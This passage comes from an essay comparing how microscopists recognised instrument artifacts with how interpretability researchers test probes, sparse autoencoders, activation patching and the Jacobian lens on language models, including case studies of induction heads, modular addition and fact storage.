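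Biologists can also look at something whose structure they already know, such as a lettered metal grid. Manufacturers draw a large grid with a letter in each square, shrink it photographically, and make a metal copy so small that it is barely visible. The same letters appear under any kind of microscope.

Hacking's best example comes from his first experience in a laboratory. An electron microscope shows small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. Hacking's mentor Richard Skaer expected to prove that they were artifacts. Slices of platelets were mounted on a lettered grid and photographed with the electron microscope. Those with striking patterns of dots were then stained with a fluorescent dye and photographed with a light microscope. The letters made it possible to find the same part of a cell in both pictures. The dots were in the same places, and within five minutes Skaer knew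 that they were not artifacts.

Electron transmission and fluorescence have almost nothing in common, so Hacking thinks it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both produced the same false pattern. For example, if a picture had 100 places where a dot could appear and each method put five dots in it at random, the two patterns would match completely about once in 75 million pictures.

This comparison did not depend on any theory of what dense bodies are, because "dense body" just means something in a platelet that shows up under an electron microscope without staining. But the calculation rules out only chance as an explanation for the match. The patterns could still match every time if something other than a real structure caused both.

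Hacking also admits that a convincing image may not be enough. In 1947, *Life* magazine printed an electron micrograph on its cover as the first photograph of the gene. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent later said that the title made no sense at the time, because biologists did not yet understand what a gene was. A researcher who labels a direction "deception" risks the same mistake, even if the direction is not an artifact.

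### Detecting and seeing

Bogen and Woodward use Hacking's account as evidence that scientists can check an instrument without explaining how it works. They add that a biologist who suspects that a stain created a structure can try another stain, or look for the structure in an unstained specimen.

Bogen and Woodward do not accept Hacking's conclusion that people see with microscopes. Hacking counts using a microscope as seeing if the image is a good map of the interactions between the specimen and the radiation that produced the image, and he includes acoustic microscopes, which use sound. Bogen and Woodward agree that scientists often use "observe" to mean "detect", but they deny that detecting something is a way of perceiving it. They describe themselves as "bearish on perception and bullish on data-analysis". Whether physicists were justified in believing in neutral currents depended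 on the photographs and the neutron background, not on how closely a bubble chamber resembles an eye.

Their position suits interpretability well. Researchers need to know how often a sparse autoencoder returns directions that the network does not use. Nobody can see a direction in a space of 2,304 dimensions, and deciding that the autoencoder lets people see one would not help.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen thinks that even well-tested microscopes do not oblige anyone to believe in what they seem to show. According to his constructive empiricism, accepting a scientific theory means believing only what it says about things people can perceive without instruments. Kusch (2015), in *Microscopes and the Theory-Ladenness of Experience in Bas van Fraassen's Recent Work*, recounts the replies that van Fraassen made to Hacking in 1985:

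- Microscopists may have adjusted one kind of microscope until its pictures agreed with another's. Their agreement would then be no coincidence, but it would not be independent evidence either.
- Two microscopes that receive the same specimen and work in similar ways will produce similar pictures, whether or not the pictures resemble the specimen.
- Hacking says he knows that the tiny grid has letters on it because people made it that way. But part of the evidence that the letters survived the shrinking is that microscopes show them, so the argument is circular.

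Kusch thinks the replies succeed but notes that many readers, including Hacking, were not persuaded. The philosopher Seager calls van Fraassen's reply formally correct but "fundamentally unsatisfying".

The worry about adjustment is serious in general, but it does not fit Skaer's dots very well. Adjusting two microscopes until both showed the letters on a grid correctly would not make them put five false dots in the same places in square P. Similar mechanisms cannot explain the match either, since the two mechanisms were so different. The circularity in the grid argument is real but limited, because a manufacturer could shrink the grid in stages and check the early stages by eye. The only further assumption is that the process keeps working the same way once the letters are too small to see. Anyone who tests a thermometer in ice and boiling water and then uses it on molten lead makes a similar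 assumption.

In *Constructive Empiricism Now*, van Fraassen (2001) proposes thinking of microscopes as engines that create new things to observe, rather than as windows. He compares their images to rainbows, which he calls "public hallucinations". Everyone can see a rainbow and a camera can record it, but there is no coloured arch in the sky. A tree's reflection in a lake is different, because people can also look at the tree and check how the reflection corresponds to it. He says nobody can do this with a single-celled animal under a microscope, and scientists merely postulate the correspondence. He claims only that it is coherent to leave open whether the image is misleading.

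Bogen and Woodward object that this would require theories to fit data instead of phenomena. A theory of lead, for example, would have to fit the scattered thermometer readings and not the melting point. Apel defends van Fraassen by arguing that a constructive empiricist can count the melting point as observable, because people would see lead melt at exactly that temperature if nothing interfered. Dinosaurs are observable in the same sense, although nobody has seen a living one. Van Fraassen could therefore accept the melting point as a phenomenon and remain agnostic about neutral currents.

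Apel is right that the distinction does not refute van Fraassen by itself. It concerns what data and phenomena are evidence for, and van Fraassen can use it while believing in only some phenomena. Bogen (2009), in *'Saving the Phenomena' and Saving the Phenomena*, gives a separate argument against him, claiming that scientists cannot make sense of observable regularities without committing themselves to causal mechanisms that they detect from data. *Experience generalized* instead argues that experience gets its authority from an unbroken physical connection with the thing experienced, which instruments can provide without human sense organs.

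Researchers can do their work without settling this dispute. Even a biologist who agrees with van Fraassen has to treat dots that appear under two microscopes differently from structures that appear only after a certain chemical treatment.

### The mesosome

Mesosomes were bag-shaped membranes that electron microscopists saw inside some kinds of bacteria. *Defending Robustness* (Culp 1994) recounts that for about fifteen years, microscopists prepared specimens in various ways and took the images as evidence for mesosomes. They eventually concluded that the preparation had produced the mesosomes.

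Researchers had some theoretical reason to welcome mesosomes. A leading model of how bacteria divide up their DNA proposed that the DNA is attached to the cell membrane. According to *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a memoir by a biologist who worked in one of the laboratories, mesosomes had no clear function but often seemed to touch the nucleoid, the region that contains a bacterium's DNA.

Around 1967, Nanne Nanninga began studying the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* by freezing the cells, splitting them and examining the broken surfaces. In *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'*, he recalls finding no mesosomes. They appeared only when he treated the cells with osmium tetroxide, a fixative that preserves cell structure, before freezing them. When he presented this at conferences, he met with disbelief and sometimes open hostility. He ended a 1971 paper by advising "some care" in drawing conclusions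 from chemically treated cells, which he says was milder than his real opinion.

Philosophers disagree about how microbiologists settled the question. Hacking's argument from the dense bodies relies on robustness, the agreement of several independent methods. In 1993, Nicolas Rasmussen argued that robustness fails the test case of the mesosome, because microscopists did not use agreement between methods to decide between conflicting observations. He also saw in the case what the sociologist Harry Collins calls the experimenter's regress. Scientists judge whether a method works by whether it gives the right result, but they need a working method to find out what the right result is. Believers in mesosomes could say that freezing had failed to show them, while skeptics could say that the fixative had created them.

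Culp replies in *Defending Robustness* that Rasmussen read too little of the research. She argues that a fuller reading shows the data against the mesosome were more robust than the data for it, and that microscopists were right to rely on the more robust data. Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, rejects both accounts. He thinks microbiologists used "reliable process reasoning", meaning they asked whether the process that produced a set of images was reliable and did not depend on agreement between different processes.

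Nanninga's experiment shows why it is not enough to count the methods that agree. Mesosomes appeared in thin slices of fixed cells and in fixed cells that he had frozen and split. These are very different ways to prepare a cell, but both began with a fixative, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

The absence of mesosomes from untreated cells was not decisive either, since the nucleoid, which certainly exists, was also hard to see in frozen cells. The appearance of mesosomes when Nanninga changed only one step was more telling. A defender could still have replied that osmium reveals mesosomes, just as a dye reveals a transparent cell. To answer this, microbiologists needed a reason to think that freezing preserves a living cell's membranes, which is a question about the reliability of the process. Agreement with other gentle methods would be one such reason, so Culp's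 and Hudson's accounts may be less opposed than they seem.

Mesosomes remained of some interest after biologists learned what caused them. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* reports that structures like mesosomes appeared frequently in *Bacillus subtilis* cells treated with a substance that harms the bacterium, and were not conspicuous in untreated cells. Similar structures often appear after treatment with antibiotics, probably because these drugs alter the cell's membranes. How often the structure appears can therefore be evidence about the cell, even though the structure may be an artifact.

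### Einstein from noise

A fixative changes the specimen. An artifact can also come from the analysis, even when the specimen contains nothing at all.

Electron cryomicroscopy finds the shapes of proteins by freezing many copies and imaging them with electrons. Electrons damage proteins, so microscopists use few electrons, and each picture is extremely noisy. Averaging many pictures brings out the shape, but the copies lie at different positions and angles, so a computer first has to line the pictures up. It often does this by trying many shifts and rotations of each picture and keeping the version that best matches a template, which is a rough guess at the shape.

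Richard Henderson's *Avoiding the Pitfalls of Single Particle Cryo-Electron Microscopy* (2013) explains how aligning noisy images with a reference picture can make that picture appear in their average. In a well-known demonstration, a computer aligns 1,000 images of random noise with a photograph of Albert Einstein, and their average is a recognizable portrait of him.

A three-pixel picture shows how this happens. Suppose the template is bright in the first pixel and dark in the other two. Each noisy picture consists of three random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

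1. The computer shifts each picture until it best matches the template, which puts its largest number in the first pixel.
2. The largest of three such numbers is 0.85 on average.
3. All three have an average of 0, so the other two must average −0.42 each.
4. The average of many aligned pictures is therefore close to (0.85, −0.42, −0.42), which is bright in the first pixel and dark in the other two.

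Without the alignment, the average would have been close to (0, 0, 0). The computer selected the position in which each picture happened to look most like the template, but it added nothing to the pictures.

More data makes this worse. With 1,000 pictures, the random variation in each pixel of the average is only about 0.03 or less, so the false pattern stands out. Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024), in *Einstein from Noise: Statistical Analysis*, prove a general version of this result. Any picture is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase that determines where its crests fall. As the number of noise pictures grows, the phases in the average converge on those of the template. The average looks like Einstein because the phases largely determine where the edges in a picture are.

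Henderson believed that a published structure of the protein HIV uses to enter cells had this fault. The researchers who published it disagreed.

Microscopists have several safeguards. They can blur the template before using it, so any fine detail in the result must come from the pictures. They can photograph the same proteins twice, tilting the specimen by a known angle in between, and check that the computer finds the same angle between the two sets. They can also divide the pictures into two halves, process them separately and compare the results. The halves must not share a detailed template, because if the template were a picture of Einstein, two halves of pure noise would both produce Einstein and agree closely.

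None of these tests requires the microscopist to know the protein's true shape, so they support premise 3. They also show that "independent" has to mean more than having no pictures in common, because two halves of a data set with no shared pictures can still produce the same error.

Interpretability researchers use a template when they propose an algorithm and then search a network for a match. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a kind of patching that searches for a transformation of the activations under which swapping them has the effects the algorithm predicts. With a flexible enough transformation, they found a perfect match for the indirect-object task in language models with random weights. These models could not do the task, so the search had produced the structure it was supposed to detect.

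A researcher can guard against this by limiting the search's flexibility and by also searching for an algorithm that the network cannot be using. If that algorithm fits as well as the proposed one, the proposed one's good fit is not evidence for it.

### Comparing the checks

Before Abbe, biologists were skilled at using an instrument whose workings they misunderstood. Interpretability researchers are in nearly the opposite position. They wrote the programs they use and can list every operation in them, but they have had much less practice in recognizing artifacts. Most of the microscopists' checks have a counterpart:

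| Check in microscopy | Counterpart in interpretability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Push a needle into the cell and watch | Patch an activation and measure the output | The patch may create a state the network never enters |
| Compare electron and fluorescence images | Compare probes, autoencoders and patching | All three often assume that features are directions |
| Prepare cells without the fixative | Repeat the analysis without a suspect assumption | Some methods do not work without the assumption |
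| Align the pictures with a different template | Search for an algorithm the network cannot be using | Wrong algorithms may be wrong in ways that are too easy to detect |
| Look at a lettered grid | Test the method on a network with a known mechanism | The network may be much simpler than a language model |

### Whether the methods are independent

Probes, autoencoders and patching can be independent even though they all work on the same activations. Skaer's two microscopes also looked at the same slices of platelet, and the comparison worked because they did. The mesosome case was different because two methods shared a fixation step that altered the specimen. Reading an activation does not alter it, so in this respect activations are like the platelets.

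The assumption that features are directions is more like the fixative. A typical probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, an autoencoder rebuilds them by adding up directions, and researchers who patch a feature usually move the activations along one direction. If the assumption is false for some concept, all three methods may go wrong in the same way.

The days of the week, which networks represent as a circle, may be an example. Suppose a network computes "two days after Friday" by rotating the circle two sevenths of a full turn, or about 103 degrees. A probe could learn a direction that separates Sunday from the other days. An autoencoder could learn nearly the same direction, and moving an activation towards it could make the network answer "Sunday". All three methods would then provide evidence for a "Sunday" feature. Activations in this direction would indeed represent Sunday,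 but the network computes with the angle, which none of the methods would have found.

Agreement between methods is much less valuable when they share an assumption. Suppose two methods each report a feature that isn't there in 10 percent of cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1 percent of cases. But if a shared assumption causes 8 of those 10 percentage points, both will be wrong in just over 8 percent of cases, and adding a third method with the same assumption will hardly reduce that figure.

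Comparing the methods is still worthwhile, because each has weaknesses that the others lack. A probe can find information that the network never uses, and patching can reveal that the information is unused. A researcher who trains a probe has to choose the concept in advance, whereas an autoencoder learns its directions without being given any concepts. So if a probe for deception and an autoencoder find the same direction, the researcher's choice of concept probably did not create it. Such agreement is good evidence against errors specific to one method, but it does not support the assumption the methods share.

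Better evidence comes from methods that do not assume features are directions. Removing whole attention heads is one such method. To study features, researchers could use a probe that can learn curves as well as straight lines. But a flexible probe can also find patterns that the network does not use, as a flexible search did in networks with random weights. Researchers who relax one assumption may therefore have to test for a different artifact.

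### Stains and patches

Biologists use dyes because living cells are transparent, but most of the dyes Hacking describes are poisons. The biologist therefore usually sees a dead cell, and some of its visible structures may be damage from the dye. Patching can also create artifacts, since it may put the network into a state that no input would produce.

Researchers sometimes replace an activation with its average over many inputs, hoping to remove information without disturbing anything else. If the days of the week lie on a circle, their average is the centre, which is one radius away from every day and which the network may never have encountered in training. If the network then gives a wrong answer, it may have lost the information about the day, or it may be responding badly to a value that does not represent any day.

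Copying the activation from another input avoids this problem, because the network does produce that value. But the copied activation may still form an unnatural combination with the network's other activations, as in the patching run on the sentence about Anna's keys.

Researchers can test whether a patched activation is unlike those that ordinary inputs produce without assuming any theory of features. They can record a layer's activations on many ordinary inputs and measure the distance from the patched activation to the nearest of them. If ordinary activations usually have a neighbour within a distance of 3, and the patched activation's nearest neighbour is 9 away, its effect on the output is doubtful evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour.

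A small distance does not show that the patch is harmless, however. In the earlier example with two neurons, honest texts gave the activations (0, 0), deceptive texts gave (1, 0), and the patch produced (0.5, 0.5). This point is 0.71 from each natural state, while the natural states are 1 apart. The patch would therefore pass a test based on distance alone, even though it activates the second neuron, which no text ever activates. A better test would also check whether each neuron stays within its usual range, though a combination of ordinary values could still have an unusual effect.

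Microscopists dealt with stains partly by finding ways to work without them. A polarizing microscope shows muscle fibres in unstained tissue because the fibres change the direction in which light waves vibrate. Parts of a transparent cell slow light by slightly different amounts, and a phase contrast microscope turns these differences into differences in brightness. The nearest equivalent in a network is to study ordinary sentences that a head happens to respond to weakly. These sentences differ in other ways too, so researchers usually need both kinds of evidence.

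Patching has one major advantage over staining. Nanninga could not examine the same cell with and without osmium, so he had to compare different cells. A researcher can run the same network on the same sentence with and without a patch, and the patch leaves no lasting change.

### Calibration on networks with known mechanisms

The lettered grid is useful because people know what a microscope should show when pointed at it. Interpretability researchers can make something similar by building a network whose mechanism they know. *Tracr* (Lindner et al., 2023) describes a compiler that converts short, readable programs into transformer weights. Researchers can apply a circuit-finding method to one of these networks and compare the result with the program it was compiled from.

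Van Fraassen's objection about the grid does not apply to compiled networks. People rely partly on microscopes to know that the letters survived the shrinking, but nobody needs a circuit-finding method to know what a compiled network does, because the compiler set each weight for a purpose. Researchers can therefore compare the method's output with the circuit itself, as one can compare a reflection with the tree. Van Fraassen thought this kind of comparison was impossible for things visible only under a microscope.

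Compiled networks are unusually tidy, though, and a method that works on them may fail on a network that learned its task. Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained small transformers to carry out known algorithms, so that their weights would look more like those of ordinary networks. They repeatedly swapped activations between inputs and adjusted the weights until each swap had the effect expected from the algorithm. This brings back some of the circularity, because patching helped to define the right answer in these networks, so they may be especially favourable to methods based on patching.

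*MIB* (Mueller et al., 2025) compared many methods on shared tests. Most of the tests use ordinary language models and score a circuit by how well it accounts for the model's behaviour, but one uses an InterpBench network with a known circuit. The best methods for finding circuits were those that estimate the effects of patching from gradients, as EAP-IG does, and those that learn which edges to keep.

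Other tests in *MIB* measure whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity, such as whether an addition requires carrying a one. A method passes if swapping the part it identifies between two inputs changes the answer as it should. The most successful method learns a direction from examples of the correct effect. The features of sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons, which is disappointing because researchers adopted autoencoders on the grounds that single neurons seemed to be poor units of analysis. The comparison between autoencoders and the most successful method is not quite even, because only the latter receives the hypothesis in advance. That also means it uses a template, but it can only look for directions, so it has less freedom than the search that succeeded on random networks.

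Several autoencoders failed a similar calibration in 2026, when Korznikov and colleagues tested them on artificial activations. This is stronger evidence against the autoencoders than a failure on a language model would be, because the artificial data met their assumptions, so false assumptions cannot explain the failure.

These tests support premise 3, because they showed researchers that a popular instrument was unreliable without requiring them to decide whether superposition is true of language models. The tests are more informative when a method fails than when it succeeds. If a method misses most of the directions in data made to suit it, researchers need separate evidence before trusting the directions it lists for a language model. Finding a built-in circuit in a small transformer is like a thermometer reading correctly in ice and boiling water, and a method that does so could still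 be wrong about a network with billions of weights.

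## Findings that survive a change of method or theory

Researchers can re-examine a finding years later with other tools or a different account of what the network does. According to premise 4 of Bogen and Woodward's argument, most well-supported findings will survive this. Their evidence came mainly from one episode in physics, and interpretability now has a few cases of its own.

### Induction heads

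Language models can learn from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Its simplest form is copying. If a prompt contains the sequence ABCAB, C is a good guess for the next token, because C followed B last time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the two kinds of attention head that produce this guess in a small model. A head in an early layer passes information about each token to the one after it, so the residual stream at C records that B came before. At the final B, a head in a later layer, called an induction head, attends to C because of that record and raises C's logit.

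In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues made the much broader claim that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning in transformers, as *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) recounts. Part of their evidence was that the heads appeared during training just as in-context learning improved sharply. Removing the heads from small models without multi-layer perceptrons also made in-context learning worse.

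The heads and their effect on copying have held up. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) scored attention heads in eight small models on how strongly they attend to the right earlier token in repeated text. The best head in each model scored between 0.87 and 0.98, while a random head would score about 0.01. Removing that head made the models worse at copying from the prompt. But removing the multi-layer perceptron in the same layer did comparable or greater damage (in Pythia-70M, 2.16 for the perceptron against 1.41 for the head, on the same scale). A whole perceptron does many things, so this doesn't show that it takes part in the copying, but it is evidence against attributing the copying to the head alone.

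The claim that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning has held up less well. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares them with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that the examples illustrate. Removing function-vector heads harmed learning from a few examples more than removing induction heads did, in all three kinds of model the paper covers. Induction heads mattered more for predicting tokens late in a text, but only in two of the three kinds and only when the researchers removed many heads.

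The description of what the heads compute has changed too. According to *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), they can copy after an exact match, but they can also give weight to partial matches and leave some probability for tokens that have not yet followed the current one. Suppose a language has four tokens, and A has been followed by B three times and by C once. Strict counting gives B a probability of 3/4, C 1/4 and the other two tokens 0. Adding 1 to every count gives B 4/8, C 2/8 and the others 1/8 each. Trained models came close to the best possible predictor of this kind when their input began with a special start token.

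An experiment in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) tests the link between induction heads and copying. It uses models with a built-in component for copying from the prompt. If networks learn induction heads because they need to copy, these models should learn fewer. They had 4 on sequences of 128 tokens, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models of the same size, and they copied better.

### Two algorithms for modular addition

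Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Researchers trained small transformers to do it and worked out an algorithm from the weights and activations. In the first account, which Nanda and colleagues gave in 2023, the network places each number *a* on a circle at an angle *ka*, where *k* is one of a few frequencies. It then multiplies the coordinates of the two numbers to find the point at the angle *k*(*a* + *b*). Each possible answer *c* receives the logit

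cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

which is largest when *c* is the right answer. Researchers call this the clock algorithm.

In the same year, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described networks that do something else. These average the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates, and the average lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the resulting logit as

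|cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor makes the two accounts easy to tell apart. On a twelve-hour clock with *k* = 30 degrees, 8 + 7 and 10 + 5 both give 3. The clock algorithm gives the right answer a logit of 1 for both sums. The pizza algorithm gives it |cos 15°| = 0.97 for 8 + 7 but |cos 75°| = 0.26 for 10 + 5, because the average of two points far apart on the circle is close to its centre. A network can compensate by using several frequencies, since two numbers far apart at one frequency may be close at another.

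The second account did not refute the first, because some networks use one algorithm and some use the other. In early 2023, the claim that networks add by multiplying coordinates would have been true of the networks already studied but not of networks in general. Zhong and colleagues' account was also incomplete, because they ran the multi-layer perceptron on every possible input to check that it doubles the angle of the averaged point, but did not explain how it does so. *Modular addition without black-boxes* later explained that step as a kind of numerical integration.

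*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of a single algorithm. It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which describes how remainders determine a number. For example, 7 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The networks do an approximate version of this. In a pizza network that adds modulo 59, a neuron with frequency 15 has peaks 59/15 ≈ 3.93 apart, so if it is active at one number, it is also active about four above and four below. Groups of neurons with other frequencies have other spacings, and the right answer is the one that fits them all. Neurons in a clock network show the same pattern.

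The circles and frequencies appear in all three accounts. Networks differ in how they combine two points, and the unifying account leaves this out. That makes the account less likely to be wrong but also less informative, since it does not predict whether 8 + 7 will get a higher logit than 10 + 5. These networks are tiny, and a computer can check every possible input, so such questions are about as easy to settle here as they could be anywhere.

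### Where a network stores a fact

A language model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Researchers have used causal tracing, a form of patching, to find where the model stores this fact. They corrupt the name with random noise so that the model no longer gives that answer, then restore one activation at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. In 2022, Meng and colleagues found strong effects in the multi-layer perceptrons of the middle layers, at the last token of the name. They took this as evidence that the model stores facts there, and they changed the facts the model gave by editing the weights of those perceptrons.

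Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that causal tracing results did not predict which layers could be edited to change a fact. They could change a fact by editing layers that tracing had not picked out. This counts against the claim that tracing shows where a fact is stored, because a method that did so should also show which layer to edit.

Both results can be true because later layers can change what earlier layers wrote. Suppose an early layer adds 3 to the "basketball" direction in the residual stream when the model is asked about Jordan's sport. A researcher could edit a later layer so that it subtracts 3 from that direction and adds 3 to "tennis". The model would then answer "tennis", even though the later layer never stored anything about Jordan. So a successful edit to a layer is poor evidence that the layer stored the fact, and knowing where a fact is stored doesn't reliably show which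 layer to edit.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives a more recent account of factual recall in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). At the token "Jordan", the model combines information about that token and the previous one, "Michael". Its perceptrons then use this to look up many facts at once, including basketball and Chicago, before the model reaches the word "sport". At later tokens, the model retrieves whichever fact is relevant.

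This account keeps both findings from causal tracing, that the name's last token matters and that the perceptrons do. It describes storage as one part of a longer process, which gives less reason to expect a single best place to edit. A practical conclusion that seemed to follow from the word "stored" failed, but the recovery scores were never in dispute.

### Circuits among ordinary neurons

Many researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because they thought circuits made of single neurons would be too large to understand. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges this belief, using Llama 3.1 8B and a standard version of the verb-agreement task.

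They judged each circuit by two measures. Faithfulness asks how much of the model's performance remains when everything outside the circuit takes its average value:

faithfulness = (score of the circuit alone − score with everything averaged) / (score of the full model − score with everything averaged)

Completeness applies the same formula to the model without the circuit, so a low value is better. If the full model has a logit difference of 4, the circuit alone 3.8, the rest of the model 0.2 and the fully averaged model 0, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

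Arora and colleagues made neuron circuits much smaller with two changes. First, they built circuits from the activations of individual neurons in the multi-layer perceptrons. Earlier comparisons had used each perceptron's output, which mixes those activations before it is added to the residual stream, and circuits made of the unmixed activations were about 100 times smaller. Second, they replaced the usual gradient method with RelP. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, as good as circuits made of autoencoder features. Using neurons also avoids the error in an autoencoder's reconstruction, which always misses part of the activation.

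The claim that a small part of the model controls verb agreement survived this change of units. So did a 2025 finding about two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, which also survived a change of tool and model. Lindsey and colleagues had used learned features to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku first works out the state. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for the same steps in a Llama model, and could change the model's answer by altering them. Arora's team knew which steps to look for, which makes a match easier to find, but altering the neurons could still have failed to change the answer.

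Researchers do not need learned features to get small circuits, at least for this kind of task. Small neuron circuits are still compatible with superposition, because a neuron that responds to both cats and cars can be one of the 200 that matter for verb agreement. The exact list of parts in a circuit necessarily changes when the units change, and earlier work on circuit instability gives little reason to rely on such lists even when the units stay the same.

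### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a small part of a language model's activations carries the unspoken steps of its reasoning. They found this part with a new tool, the Jacobian lens.

An older tool, the logit lens, takes the residual stream at a middle layer and converts it directly into token scores, as if there were no later layers. This often gives nonsense in early layers, because later layers change which directions stand for what. The Jacobian lens corrects for the change. A Jacobian is a table of rates, each giving how much one number in the final layer changes when one number in an earlier layer changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts and over the effects on the same position and all later ones:

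*J*<sub>*l*</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>*l*, *t*</sub>

Here *h*<sub>*l*, *t*</sub> is the stream at layer *l* and position *t*, and *t*′ is the same position or a later one. The method reads an activation by multiplying it by *J*<sub>*l*</sub> and converting the result into token scores in the usual way.

A simplified residual stream of two numbers illustrates the difference between the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. Suppose that in the final layer, the first number raises the score of "ant" and the second raises the score of "spider", and that the layers between the middle and the end turn any increase in the first number into an increase twice as large in the second. For a middle-layer activation of (3, 0), the logit lens gives "ant" because it applies the final layer's scoring directly. The Jacobian lens first converts the activation to (0, 6), so it gives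 "spider", which is what the activation tends to make the model say.

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the "J-space" as the set of activations that are sums of a few of these directions, usually 25 at most, with positive weights. The J-space component of the activations never accounted for more than 10 percent of their variance.

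In their main tests, the researchers changed the model's activations directly. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's strengths along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model answered 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

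One possible confounder is that the direction for "spider" contains a little of "8". The researchers therefore compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers. Swapping the concepts took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

The researchers also represented each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply it. They split this average into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, and tested both on 90 prompts. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected 61 percent of the time, although that part had only 10 to 15 percent of the variance. Swapping the remainder worked 28 percent of the time, but only 6 percent when they held the J-space part at its normal values. This is better evidence than the lens's word lists because the concept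 representations came from a different method, though both methods represent concepts as directions.

### Effects and borrowed terms

Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-space in terms of global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. It holds that most of the brain's processing happens in specialized processors, outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace with limited room and reaches all of these processors. The borrowed terms imply more than the experiments measured:

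| Term | What the researchers measured | What the term means in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | Exchanging one concept for another, such as France for China, gave the right answers to various questions in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength | Every specialized processor receives the same information |
| Limited capacity | About 25 directions were active at once, but only about six unrelated words from a list | Contents compete for a bottleneck, and people can hold three or four items |
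| Ignition | A blend of two country names became nearly one or the other from about 38 percent of the way through the network | Activity suddenly amplifies itself and spreads through the brain |
| Automatic processing | Exchanging Spanish for French changed which author the model named, but it still continued the passage in Spanish | Processing happens without awareness |

The claim in the last row could be circular. Gurnee and colleagues note that some tasks that do not need the J-space are not intuitively automatic, and suggest that one could define automatic tasks as those that do not need it. The claim that automatic tasks do not need the J-space would then be true by definition. The result about Spanish does not depend on the definition, since anyone can check whether the model kept writing in Spanish.

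Anthropic goes further in its public summary of the research, stating that without its J-space Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". In the experiment behind this claim, researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position and tested the model on fourteen tasks. With the heaviest removal, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, and translation, summaries and sonnets became much worse. But scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, hardly changed. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working. A list of the affected tasks is more accurate than the summary, and would still be correct if psychologists gave up the idea of higher-order functions.

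Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark in their commentary. They think it meets their first criterion for a conscious machine, that selected information becomes available for flexible use. But they point out that the J-space has no dedicated neurons, that a transformer lacks the brain's recurrent loops, and that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". The analysis of blended names was done partly in response to the first draft of their commentary, so the theory led to a useful experiment whether or not it is true of language models.

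In another of the commentaries, Patrick Butlin and colleagues separate three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form one connected system, with shared mechanisms that control what enters the system and what it affects. The strongest is that the system is a workspace as the theory describes it, which would require specialized modules that it serves. They find strong evidence for the first claim and want more evidence for the second. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not shown that the rest of the model consists of such modules.

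### Checking the workspace result

Nanda, who had an advance draft, repeated some of the experiments with colleagues on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The translation results replicated, and swapping concepts had a weak positive effect on what the model reported. For two-step questions, swapping the answers worked better than swapping the intermediate concepts, so the team could not rule out, in this model, the confounder Anthropic had tested for. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda thinks may be due to a weaker model or to mistakes by the team. Nanda nevertheless accepts that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate steps, but takes no firm position on whether it is a global workspace.

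This replication used a new model but the same tool. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, adds an example from Gemma 3 4B, where the lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, before the logit lens showed the word at all. The example is only weak support because it uses one prompt and no intervention.

Removing the J-space has a further limitation as a test, which He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, bring out. Suppose one part of a network knows who holds each object and another knows where each person is. If cutting the connection between them makes the network fail to locate the football, the first part may have sent the holder's name for the second to look up, or it may have sent the finished answer. He and Wu tell these apart with a message from another input:

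- In the original input, Bill is in the hospital and Jeff is in the room with the football.
- In the other input, it is Bill who has the football, and Bill is now in the kitchen.
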